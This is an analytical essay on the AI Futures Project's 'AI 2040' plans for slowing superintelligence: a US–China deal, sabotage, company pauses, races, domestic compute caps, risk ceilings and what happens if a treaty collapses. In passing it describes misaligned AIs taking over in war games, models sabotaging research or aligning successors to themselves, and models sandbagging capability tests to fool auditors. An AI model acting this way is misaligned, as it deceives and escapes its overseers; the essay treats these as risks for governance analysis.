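Greenblatt's 2025 essay makes this easier to believe because its plans provide different amounts of time for safety work. Strong international cooperation provides ten years, the American government alone might secure one to three years, and a leading company might have two to nine months. A deal that lasted only four years would still provide more time than any of these plans except the first. However, the essay's shorter delays do not come from badly run treaties, which can have problems of their own.

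The project has tested this a little in its war games. In about ten of them, the players began with an informal agreement between America and China to attempt something like Plan A. These games went much better on average than the others, but some still ended horribly. In one, the players limited compute without requiring companies to publish their research. They couldn't see what the compute was for, so they kept cutting it. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new administration removed the limits, companies rushed to build superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice.

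Two games are very weak evidence, but they are consistent with what Greenblatt said, since the players had left out transparency, which is half of what he considers the core. However, transparency is also the part Kokotajlo thinks least likely to happen. It has some support inside the industry, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI singled it out for praise. Yet even some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought it was merely nice to have and that more normal auditing would probably be enough.

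Kokotajlo does not trust normal auditors and has suggested using AIs instead. Chinese inspectors would bring a device containing their own AIs into an American data centre, and American inspectors would do the same in China. The AIs would examine everything, report only whether anyone was breaking the rules, and then be deleted along with any secrets they had seen. This would be much less of a burden on the companies than publishing their research, but no one has built the device yet.

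## If there is no deal with China: Plans B, C and D

In *Plan A*, a new American president has to decide in 2029 what to do about superintelligence. Plans B, C and D are other choices the president could make at that point, though their letters and the failed talks with China in their stories make them look like steps to try in order. The talks fail because America won't let China check what it is doing, which Plan A allows from the start. None of the three stories therefore shows China refusing the offer America makes in Plan A.

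Without a deal, the president's options depend on when the attempt fails. If China refuses early on, America has lost some months but little else. If a deal collapses after several years, the world has far more chips and the companies have already published their research.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, treats the other plans as fallbacks. He reduces the project's list to two. His Plan A is any attempt at a long global pause, including a shutdown. His Plan C combines the project's Plans B, C+ (domestic regulation), C and, up to a point, D, and applies if nobody secures the pause. He wants people to work as hard as they can for his Plan A while preparing to carry out his Plan C competently. This is sensible advice, but his Plan C is very broad. It covers both a company that stops training for two months and a government that attacks Chinese data centres. These need quite different preparations,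 and the attack is likely to start a war.

### Plan B: sabotage China

Plan B opens with the president announcing a coalition led by the United States. Countries that join and follow its rules get access to frontier AI. Hamamoto quotes the president as saying that those that refuse "will become our adversaries". The government merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the main American AI companies into one project under the president's final control. It also sabotages China's AI programme to gain time for safety work.

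The kinetic version of Plan B adds physical force to cyberattacks and supply-chain interference, and makes takeoff about a year longer than the cyber version does. It also carries a much greater risk of war, because a government would find it harder to keep quiet about a destroyed data centre than a hacked one.

A president might not be able to stay with the milder version. In the story, the rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president's two options, both bad, are to hand over control to the AIs or escalate towards war. Each country escalates because it fears the other will get there first, and the authors don't make either one the villain.

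Other countries have no satisfying way to verify that America is following the rules, because America will not let foreign inspectors into its data centres. They would have to trust a president who controls the coalition's most powerful AI. Some governments might join anyway if the alternative was exclusion. In *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the United States has already started asking its partners to choose, citing a leaked State Department letter that warned 35 partner countries they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. This resembles Plan B's diplomacy, although a membership rule is much milder than sabotage.

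The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B. If a government did it well, it might slow AI for longer than Plan C would. But they think the risk of war is high, and that even a well-executed Plan B is "significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S", the shutdown. They also worry that a government would carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown, which would have all the drawbacks of a race, plus more concentrated power and earlier escalation.

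This seems quite likely. Sabotage appeals to officials who simply want to beat China, and once it works, they have little reason to slow down. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the president turns down a pause treaty because his side is winning, and Plan B is designed to put a president in the same position.

A government could turn to Plan B after failing to get a deal, and could tell its allies that it had tried diplomacy first. If the two countries had already declared their data centres, American planners would know which sites to target. But Chinese officials would realise this too, and if they expected sabotage after failed talks, they would have a good reason not to declare everything. A president who openly kept Plan B in reserve could therefore make Plan A harder to get. The threat might also make China more willing to agree, since fear of what America would do with superintelligence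 is one of its reasons for accepting the deal in *Plan A*.

Going from Plan B to Plan A would be much harder. After attacking some of China's data centres, America would have trouble persuading China to open the others to American inspectors. A president willing to consider both plans should therefore try the deal first.

### Plan C: spend the lead

In Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let countries like them have their own frontier projects. The talks fail over verification. When AI is about to fully automate AI research, the leading American company reluctantly pauses.

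The pause ends because, while the company waits, its American competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they could spend 20 per cent of their compute on safety and "still move comfortably faster than China". They go back to using AI to build better AI, and *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for what happens next. Mowshowitz compares that ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw, and thinks its authors made things turn out well to show that it was possible in theory. Because Plan C borrows that ending, its story is weak evidence that a late pause would work.

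How long the company could pause depends on how far ahead it is. In his 2025 essay on misalignment plans, Greenblatt assumed a lead of two to nine months. He and Larsen later wrote what they labelled a very rough draft of an alignment roadmap for a responsible company in a Plan C situation. According to an online summary, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, they allowed for a lead of one to twelve months and thought a misaligned takeover was arguably the most likely outcome. In the main text of *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone.

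CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is already attempting something like this. Judging by the company's behaviour, CA23 thinks it intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause there to use its lead to work on alignment, and then finish the intelligence explosion. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. In the strategy's favour, CA23 says that it is one of very few plans that anyone has fully laid out, and that it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. In that case, though, there would be little reason to pause.

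Companies could pause for longer if they did it together. Alexander imagines two companies that are level with each other, so neither could pause alone without falling behind. If both are willing to stop, and the nearest company that isn't willing is two months behind, they can pause for two months. He would have them wait until the last possible moment to pause, so that they could do the alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Those AIs would be the most useful assistants available, but also the most dangerous to rely on. Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right.

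The authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". They think the safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year and asked when anyone had ever solved such a problem in three months.

The authors' estimates of the takeover risk under Plan C range from about 20 per cent (Greenblatt) to roughly 70 per cent (Larsen and Kokotajlo). Someone who agreed with Greenblatt would still think Plan C very dangerous, but could accept it as a fallback and refuse a badly designed treaty, while someone who agreed with Larsen would accept a treaty with many flaws to avoid Plan C.

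Plan C would be fairly easy to turn to if talks failed, because it needs one willing company and no agreement between governments. But the company must still have its lead. If the attempt at Plan A had gone far enough for companies to publish their research, much of that lead would be gone, since one purpose of publishing is to let everyone catch up.

Preparing for Plan C is harder to combine with campaigning for Plan A. Alexander says a global pause benefits from public awareness, educated politicians and better verification technology, while Plan C benefits from companies that take alignment seriously, have good alignment teams, are as far ahead as possible and will actually stop when necessary. Until about 2023, he says, people in AI safety thought a pause was unlikely and mainly prepared for something like Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause once ChatGPT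 got the public's attention, but that they have now gone too far. He uses "SURA" for the view that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, even if everyone else keeps racing. He objects that this gives up the fallback for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

He is right that a careful company that stops today can't use its lead later. But until it stops, a company preparing for Plan C looks much like one that is racing. It has to stay ahead, which pushes its rivals to go faster, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether it will stop. If it doesn't, the result is Plan D.

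### Plan D: race

The president in Plan D promises "light-touch AI regulation to prioritize AI innovation". The companies automate their own research, race each other through the intelligence explosion and call this "responsible scaling". They publish long model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results, and brief the executive branch and outside auditors. The policy towards China is to reach superintelligence first. In Lifland's supplement, this scenario would count as Plan E if the companies spent less than 1 per cent of their resources on safety.

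Hamamoto gives the dates and the speed of software research compared with today.

| Date | Milestone | Speed of AI software research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | Automated Coder | 5× |
| Mid-2030 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25× |
| Late 2030 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 250× |
| Late 2030 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 2,000× |
| Early 2031 | Superintelligence | 10,000× |

Superintelligence therefore arrives about a year after the Automated Coder, compared with nine months in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's launch post put it slightly earlier, in 2030. At 250 times today's speed, the companies would do about twenty years of software research in the month a regulator might take to investigate a complaint. For what happens next, the authors refer readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*.

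They call Plan D "atrocious" because of the same three dangers that Kokotajlo gives as reasons for a deal. They don't expect companies to keep control of their AIs while developing them at nearly full speed, although one of the six, presumably Greenblatt, puts the chance of losing control at about 40 per cent. Even if the AIs were aligned, a chief executive or president would be too tempted to use them to become a dictator. There could also be a third world war, because China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil would eventually realise that America was about to start an intelligence explosion, and would fear economic and military domination.

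The risk of war in a race makes Plan B look a little less bad. Sabotage could start a war, but so could a race in which America attacks no one, because other countries might attack first. A fair comparison would weigh the risk of war under each plan, but the authors' published estimates don't separate out those risks.

Larsen gives Plan D a 50 per cent chance, Kokotajlo and Dean 30, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25. The other four consider the race the most likely single plan but think it probably won't happen. Kokotajlo's figure probably predates the Hugging Face incident, which led him to think a race was barely more likely than a deal.

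Plan D is so likely because nobody has to choose it. The AI Futures Project describes the alternatives to Plan A as the main ways America could respond "(or not)", and Plan D is what happens if it doesn't. It doesn't require a foreign government to agree to anything, Congress to pass a law, or any company to give up an advantage. Mowshowitz wrote in July that the world had been on this path before Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the government to intervene, and mostly still was.

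For the same reason, a government that failed to get a deal would end up with Plan D by default if it did not organise anything else in time.

### What each plan buys

The next table compares the plans as fallbacks. The extra time is Lifland's estimate of how long takeoff would last under each plan, minus his estimate for a race.

| Plan | Extra time | Safety effort | What it needs from others | After failed talks |
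|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | About 1 year (cyber) or 2 years (kinetic) | Whatever the president chooses | Loyal allies, and a China that doesn't go to war | Available, but makes a later deal much harder |
| C | About 5 weeks | 20% of compute, in the companies' offer | Rivals that stay behind or also stop | Available while the lead lasts |
| D | None | At least 1% of resources | Nothing | Happens by default |

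Five weeks is surprisingly short, but it comes from subtracting two rough figures, about 1.1 years for Plan C and about a year for Plan D, so it isn't very reliable. It does fit Lifland's definition of Plan C, which requires a slowdown of only a month or more. He puts the risk of takeover 15 percentage points lower under Plan C than under Plan D. Five weeks could hardly achieve this alone, so he must expect most of the benefit to come from how the company behaves, including how much of its compute it spends on safety.

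That difference could be large. If the 500,000 H100-equivalent-years that safety research gets in a race are 1 per cent of the companies' compute, then 20 per cent would be 10 million, or twenty times as much. Plan A's 100 billion is still ten thousand times more than that. But a company can promise compute more easily than people, because it can't find thousands of alignment researchers in a few weeks. AIs would have to do most of the extra work, and the company would be relying on them before it knew whether they were aligned.

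Plan B provides much more time, but the president alone decides how to use it. Because the president controls the only American project, no domestic competitor is forcing the pace. A cautious president could use most of the lead to work on safety, but an impatient one could use none of it for that, and outside researchers would have little chance of finding out.

### Greenblatt's earlier letters

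Greenblatt's 2025 essay used the same letters differently, to label what would be best at each level of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to do about misalignment.

| Letter | Greenblatt in 2025 | *AI 2040* in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Enough will for a strong international agreement, with about ten years for safety work | A verified slowdown agreed with China |
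| B | The American government makes its companies' lead a priority, which buys one to three years | America sabotages China to lengthen its lead |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend a lead of two to nine months | The leading company spends some of its lead |
| D | The company's leaders don't take the risk very seriously, but a small group of staff works on it | A race, with at least 1% of resources going to safety |
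| E | Hardly anyone makes an effort | A race, with less than 1% going to safety |

Greenblatt's and Lifland's versions of Plans A and C are nearly the same. Their versions of D and E also match closely, except that Greenblatt described the people inside the company and Lifland set a minimum share of resources. The time periods are harder to compare because Greenblatt counted the time available for safety work, while Lifland measures the whole of takeoff.

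The 2025 essay and the supplement differ most on Plan B. Greenblatt defined his Plan B by how much the government cared about the lead, not by how it extended that lead. A government could carry out his version partly through better security and export controls, without attacking anyone. Some of that now belongs to Plan C+, which the supplement lists separately. The 2025 essay also has no lettered plan for a shutdown.

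The 2025 list works much better as a set of fallbacks. Each plan needs less political will than the one before, so people who can't get an international agreement can turn to the next letter for the best remaining plan. The 2026 letters don't work this way, because Plan B requires a president to take over the AI companies and risk a war, which surely needs as much political will as signing a treaty. But the will could come from a different source. A government needs to fear AI before it will accept Plan A, whereas hostility to China might be enough for Plan B, and a failed negotiation would probably increase that hostility. Hostility would also be more likely to lead to the sabotage than the slowdown.

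## Regulating at home before or without a deal

Under Plan C+, the American government makes its own AI companies slow down and uses part of the country's lead to work on safety, without needing to sign a treaty with China or attack it. In Plan C, the leading company decides for itself whether to slow down. Lifland estimates that Plan C+ would add about six months to takeoff but still leave a 55 per cent chance of a misaligned takeover. The AI Futures Project doesn't think that is good enough, but it now thinks regulation at home is probably the place to start.

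### How domestic rules came first

Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest essay on the AI Futures Project's blog, described the four plans the project was then using, A to D. None was built around domestic regulation. Marsh wanted the US government to learn much more about AI and to prepare to verify a deal with China. He was comfortable with only a few specific policies, such as a registry of AI chips, and none of them would have slowed an American company. *Plan A* keeps the same priorities, putting the deal with China before any serious regulation at home.

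In July 2026, within weeks of the scenario's launch, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that now has 1,386 signatures. Pacing means deliberately controlling when companies develop AIs above a given capability level. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask the government to slow anyone down yet, or to act without other countries. According to one comment published with the letter, pacing works only if it is done internationally.

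The AI Futures Project replied a week later with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for the United States alone that took about a week to write. The paper gives several reasons for starting at home. The government can act without waiting for another country to agree. Officials would gain experience they could later use in an international agreement. And because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, slowing the United States would slow China too. Kokotajlo had said much the same in the July interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised. One of his examples was a rule requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their compute for customers and 20 per cent for research.

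By December the project was calling for much more than a first step. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down as in Plan B. Alexander counts Plan C+ as one of the fallbacks if there is no global pause, whereas Lifland treats domestic regulation as the way to get one.

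### Limits on compute

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that people were calling for pacing without knowing what it meant or how anyone would enforce it. The project's August proposals are at least specific: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for particular uses, a rule about which models may assist AI research, and a ceiling on risk.

The pause is the simplest option because auditors would have only one permitted use of compute to check. Companies would have to use all their compute for inference for outside customers and leave idle any they couldn't sell. They could still stockpile training data and make inference more efficient, but they could not train a frontier model. AI 2040: Plan A presents the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce rules that allow training again.

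The compute minimums would allow a little work on making models more capable. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for that work. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the shares. AI 2040: Plan A suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

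It would be much harder to check that safety research was really about safety, since most research is probably a mixture of safety and capabilities work. Plan A would make companies publish the code and results, so a company that used its safety allocation to improve capabilities would pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors. But a company that has to publish its experiments may not want to run them on its best code, and safety work on inferior systems is less useful. Plan A would therefore start the safety allocation at about 5 per cent, allow some redactions, and raise the allocation once it seemed to be producing more safety than capabilities. Even then, the plan's model assumes that the published work would improve capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would.

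Customers provide another loophole. A company could sell inference to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with it, and buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The proposal bans both, so auditors would have to follow the data as well as the compute. They would also test how capable the models were becoming, so that the government could adjust the minimums. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but AI 2040 argues that auditors could probably catch this by training the models on AI research tasks and seeing what they could really do.

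In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would limit the share used for capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and most of the freed compute goes to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

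A fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while AIs are still relatively weak, a serious drawback that the August authors themselves point out. They would rather have the time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and the AIs are good enough to help with alignment.

### Older models for AI research

The project's rule about models gives people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming less reason to object. Companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule would barely restrict them. It would restrict them much more in an intelligence explosion, because the old model would be far behind.

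Under the rule, the public would also probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, and a misaligned model would have to wait to sabotage research or shape its successor. But auditors would have to inspect what an AI was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for safety work and testing would be useful but easy to abuse. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post thought it would be quite hard to define when training ends, and worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment.

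Anthropic has since adopted a much weaker version. In September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model can help improve future ones. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026).

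Lifland estimated what these measures would achieve, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table also includes the compute cap for comparison.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
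| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Delaying pretraining achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period does more because it applies to each new model. Its effect is still small, because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the project's own takeoff model, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's.

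Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September essay to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the proposed speed to 85. Lifland was kinder, since even a short wait lets a company practise the technique.

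In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. His objection applies to the 14-day wait, which Anthropic can shorten whenever a competitor gets too close. It applies less to the legally required waiting period Amodei wants, which would bind Anthropic too. But any rule that slows all companies equally also helps the leader stay ahead.

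### A ceiling on risk

In August, the project's best guess at the ideal system was to limit risk directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over some future period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates. If the average exceeded the limit, the company would have to become safer or slow down.

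Such a risk limit rewards precautions that the other rules don't. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, slowing down probably helps, but regulators really want the company to stop using that model. The limit gives it a reason to stop. It also gives companies a reason to agree among themselves on safer designs, even ones that are ten times less efficient.

The authors illustrate the limit with an example. They suppose that a full-speed takeoff, measured here from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in takeover. They also suppose that regulation could reduce that chance to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. They say that each of three frontier companies could then run an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month.

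If the companies' risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover in *n* months is 1 − 0.99³ⁿ. After 17 months this comes to 40 per cent, so *AI 2040* has the right figure for a takeoff of that length. But its full-speed takeoff already lasts 18 months, and the point of regulation is to make the takeoff longer.

| Length of takeoff | Total risk at 1% a month for each of three companies |
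|---|---|
| 17 months | 40% |
| 18 months | 42% |
| 30 months | 60% |
| 46 months | 75% |

If regulation added a year, the companies' risk would have to average less than 0.6 per cent a month to keep the total at 40 per cent. At 1 per cent a month, a takeoff of nearly four years would be as dangerous as the race. The total would be somewhat lower if the companies tended to fail for the same reasons, but it would still grow with each month of takeoff. The government therefore has to lower the monthly limit as takeoff gets longer, or set a limit for the whole period.

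Even a risk of 1 per cent a month is enormous by the standards of other industries. AI 2040: Plan A compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion for each hour of flight. One per cent a month is about one in 73,000 an hour, some 14,000 times as high, and the accident would be the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Plan A says companies might still struggle to keep the risk that low, because so much changes so quickly during an intelligence explosion.

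The risk estimates are also the weakest part of the system. METR's existing report on AI companies gives no numerical estimate of risk, so assessors would have to produce numbers in a way nobody has before, under pressure from companies with a lot to lose. A hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that applied to everyone. A company that only has to keep its risk low this month might also neglect research on long-term alignment.

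By the end of November the project's blog had published a post against a similar idea, safety-case-based pacing, which requires a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) wrote that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, and companies would probably carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He also compared the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than you expect.

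The August paper had already warned that a risk limit would take longer to prepare and could be worse than nothing if a government did it badly, so the project's current preference for the cruder compute cap is not exactly a reversal. That preference seems sensible if the intelligence explosion is only a year or so away, because nobody is likely to build a trustworthy profession of AI risk assessors in that time.

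### Whether China would win

One reader of the August post objected that if AI is as dangerous as the authors fear, it is all the more important for the West to win. In its reply, the project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months. Much of China's progress comes from using algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. If the United States stopped, China would have nothing new to copy, so the project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up.

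A complete halt could gain at most that year, and a government that used all of it would have no lead left. AI 2040 says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but officials would have to know how far China had got and act in time. A cautious government would therefore keep several months in reserve. Lifland's estimate that Plan C+ adds about six months to takeoff fits this, although he may not have worked it out that way.

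The project's argument about security is more persuasive, because it should appeal even to someone who cares only about beating China. American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. If they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it shortly afterwards, as its spies steal Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. If they slow down and improve their security as fast as possible, they might have a larger lead when it matters most. But this works only if they improve their security, which a rule about compute would not make them do.

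Security also affects when to slow down. While theft is easy, spending time with weaker models is safer because there is less to steal. Once security is good, it makes more sense to save the slowdown for later.

China might also regulate its own companies, either because it wants AI to be safe or because it expects something in return. Amodei mentions in his November essay that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which would at least be a channel for such discussions. But if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese leaders don't yet worry much about losing control of AI, they might see an American pause simply as a chance to catch up.

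### Who could impose the rules

The August authors wrote that the US government could require pacing immediately, with essentially no further preparation. A reader replied that no law allowed it. Officials might try to use emergency economic powers, but the reader pointed out that the Supreme Court had recently refused to let the president impose tariffs under them. Officials might also try the Defense Production Act, but the reader noted that Congress wrote it to make factories produce more, not less. A new law would take time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts took about 8 months after the Enron scandal, and the Dodd-Frank Act took about 15 months after the financial crisis. An agency would then need another 12 to 24 months to write its rules, and companies could challenge them in court. The reader expected the whole process to take four to six years.

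Even by the fastest of these figures, a bill started in December 2026 would not produce an enforceable rule until August 2028. The project now expects AI to overtake human researchers in 2027.

Another reader thought this was far too pessimistic, since Congress passed emergency bills within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the pandemic. The administration had also needed no new law to force Anthropic to withdraw models. Both readers have a point, because a frightened government can act very quickly, but its rules might not survive a lawsuit, and it would have had no time to make them good. This is a reason to draft a bill before the emergency, as a third reader suggested.

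The auditors would also need a law guaranteeing their access. METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but the company granted it voluntarily and could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to stop a training run. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to access even if the bank objects. Amodei has proposed making such access compulsory for every frontier company, and Lifland supports the proposal.

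Kokotajlo testified to the Senate on 30 September. By early December, members of Congress had put forward several bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to Parekh, so the next Congress may have different priorities.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks pacing or a pause may have to start within 6 to 12 months, and doesn't expect Washington to act in time without a disaster about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face incident. He would rather persuade the companies directly, or get California to pass a law or issue an executive order. The August authors also thought that a state government or an agreement between companies might be enough for some of their proposals. A state law would avoid the wait for Congress, but it would be a strange basis for talks with China, since only the federal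 government can conduct them.

In August the authors were confident about pacing aggressively from roughly the Automated Coder onwards, but disagreed about whether to start immediately. They all wanted to begin with a trial, such as requiring companies to spend 5 to 20 per cent of their compute on safety. After the November forecasts, they have little time left for trials.

### More than a year

The project says domestic pacing can gain "at most a year or so" if China does not also slow down, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Whether a year is enough depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not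 build powerful AI first. If he is right about alignment, domestic regulation could provide most of the needed risk reduction, though his own 60-day wait would add only about four months.

Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AIs helping, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. Larsen and Dean say that the year their cap would provide is most likely not enough to prevent a takeover, and that the government should use it to negotiate Plan A or a shutdown.

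Other goals besides more time also depend on other countries. An American regulator can't control what China builds, so it can't know how much risk it will eventually have to accept to stay ahead. The project also hesitates to recommend total research transparency for the United States alone, because China would get the algorithms and give nothing in return, so it asks companies to publish only their safety research. Under Plan C+, outsiders would know much less about how companies train their models than under Plan A, and a few American companies would probably still control the most capable AIs.

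## What happens if the agreement breaks down

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives some discouraging precedents for how long such a deal might last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 over Ukraine and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A has to last at least a decade, while AI transforms the economies of everyone who signed it.

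In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described several ways the agreement could end. A country might openly start an intelligence explosion and ignore the others' threats. It might stop letting anyone see what its data centres were doing. Two countries might also clash over something unrelated, such as Taiwan. Whatever the cause, he wants the world to return to roughly where it was before the deal, which is hard to arrange because by then the world will have spent years building data centres.

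### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raised this problem when he commented on a draft of *Plan A*. His critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds enormous structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. He admits that the analogy is flawed.

If the agreement breaks down, the main thing that could speed up an intelligence explosion is the compute built up in the meantime. Under Plan A, governments hold back software progress from about 2030 but let the stock of chips keep growing. By the AI Futures Project's figures, it grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and by between 25 and 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040. The project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. So if compute has grown by a factor of *C*, the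 explosion goes roughly *C*^0.7 times as fast.

| Deal ends in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | What would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 100× | 25× | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000× | about 600× | about 14 hours |

The second row assumes that growth after 2034 is in the middle of the project's range. The full range gives anything from 5 hours to a day and a half.

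I wouldn't take the 14 hours literally. It comes from extrapolating a rough rule across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and some experiments presumably take a certain amount of time however many chips a company has. On the other hand, the calculation starts a year away from superintelligence, whereas the companies in *Plan A* already have Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 2040, so they have less far to go. Kokotajlo's guess for 2033 is about a month, compared with Davidson's two weeks, but governments would struggle to respond sensibly even in a month.

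Companies in the scenario can research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could also start using all the forbidden algorithms immediately. More countries and companies become able to do this during the 2030s, since Plan A is meant to help them catch up. Each might be tempted to go first for fear that another will.

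How much harm a collapse would do depends on how bad things were going to be anyway. Davidson says that if a race is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, making it a hundred times faster can't make it much worse. But someone who thinks a shortage of compute would prevent a software-driven explosion altogether might put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and on that view a broken deal could cause the explosion it was supposed to prevent.

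*Plan A*'s authors disagree about how much worse a collapsed deal could be than racing from the start. Kokotajlo gives a race only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, so by his estimate a collapsed deal could lower that chance by at most ten percentage points. Greenblatt gives a race a 55 per cent chance, so by his estimate the drop could be as large as 55 points.

Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 72 per cent under Plan A and 25 per cent in a race. If every collapse of the deal ended in takeover, Plan A would still be safer than a race as long as the deal collapsed less than about 65 per cent of the time. With Greenblatt's estimate of 55 per cent for a race, that limit falls to 24 per cent. Both limits are probably too strict, because Lifland's 72 per cent presumably already allows for some collapses.

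### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A anticipates this problem and makes its answer central to the plan. The AI Futures Project describes humanity as intentionally entering "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States and China can each destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. Kokotajlo suggests two ways to do this and would use both.

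One option is a kill switch. American chips would work only as long as they kept receiving an encrypted message from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either country could shut down the other's AI by stopping its messages, without hurting anyone. But officials in either country might reasonably suspect that the other had found a way around the switch.

The other way is much cruder and harder to cheat. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, each country can seize what the other has built. Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck their own chips before the troops arrive, which would work just as well. He prefers this to leaving American data centres in northern Virginia, where China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington to destroy them.

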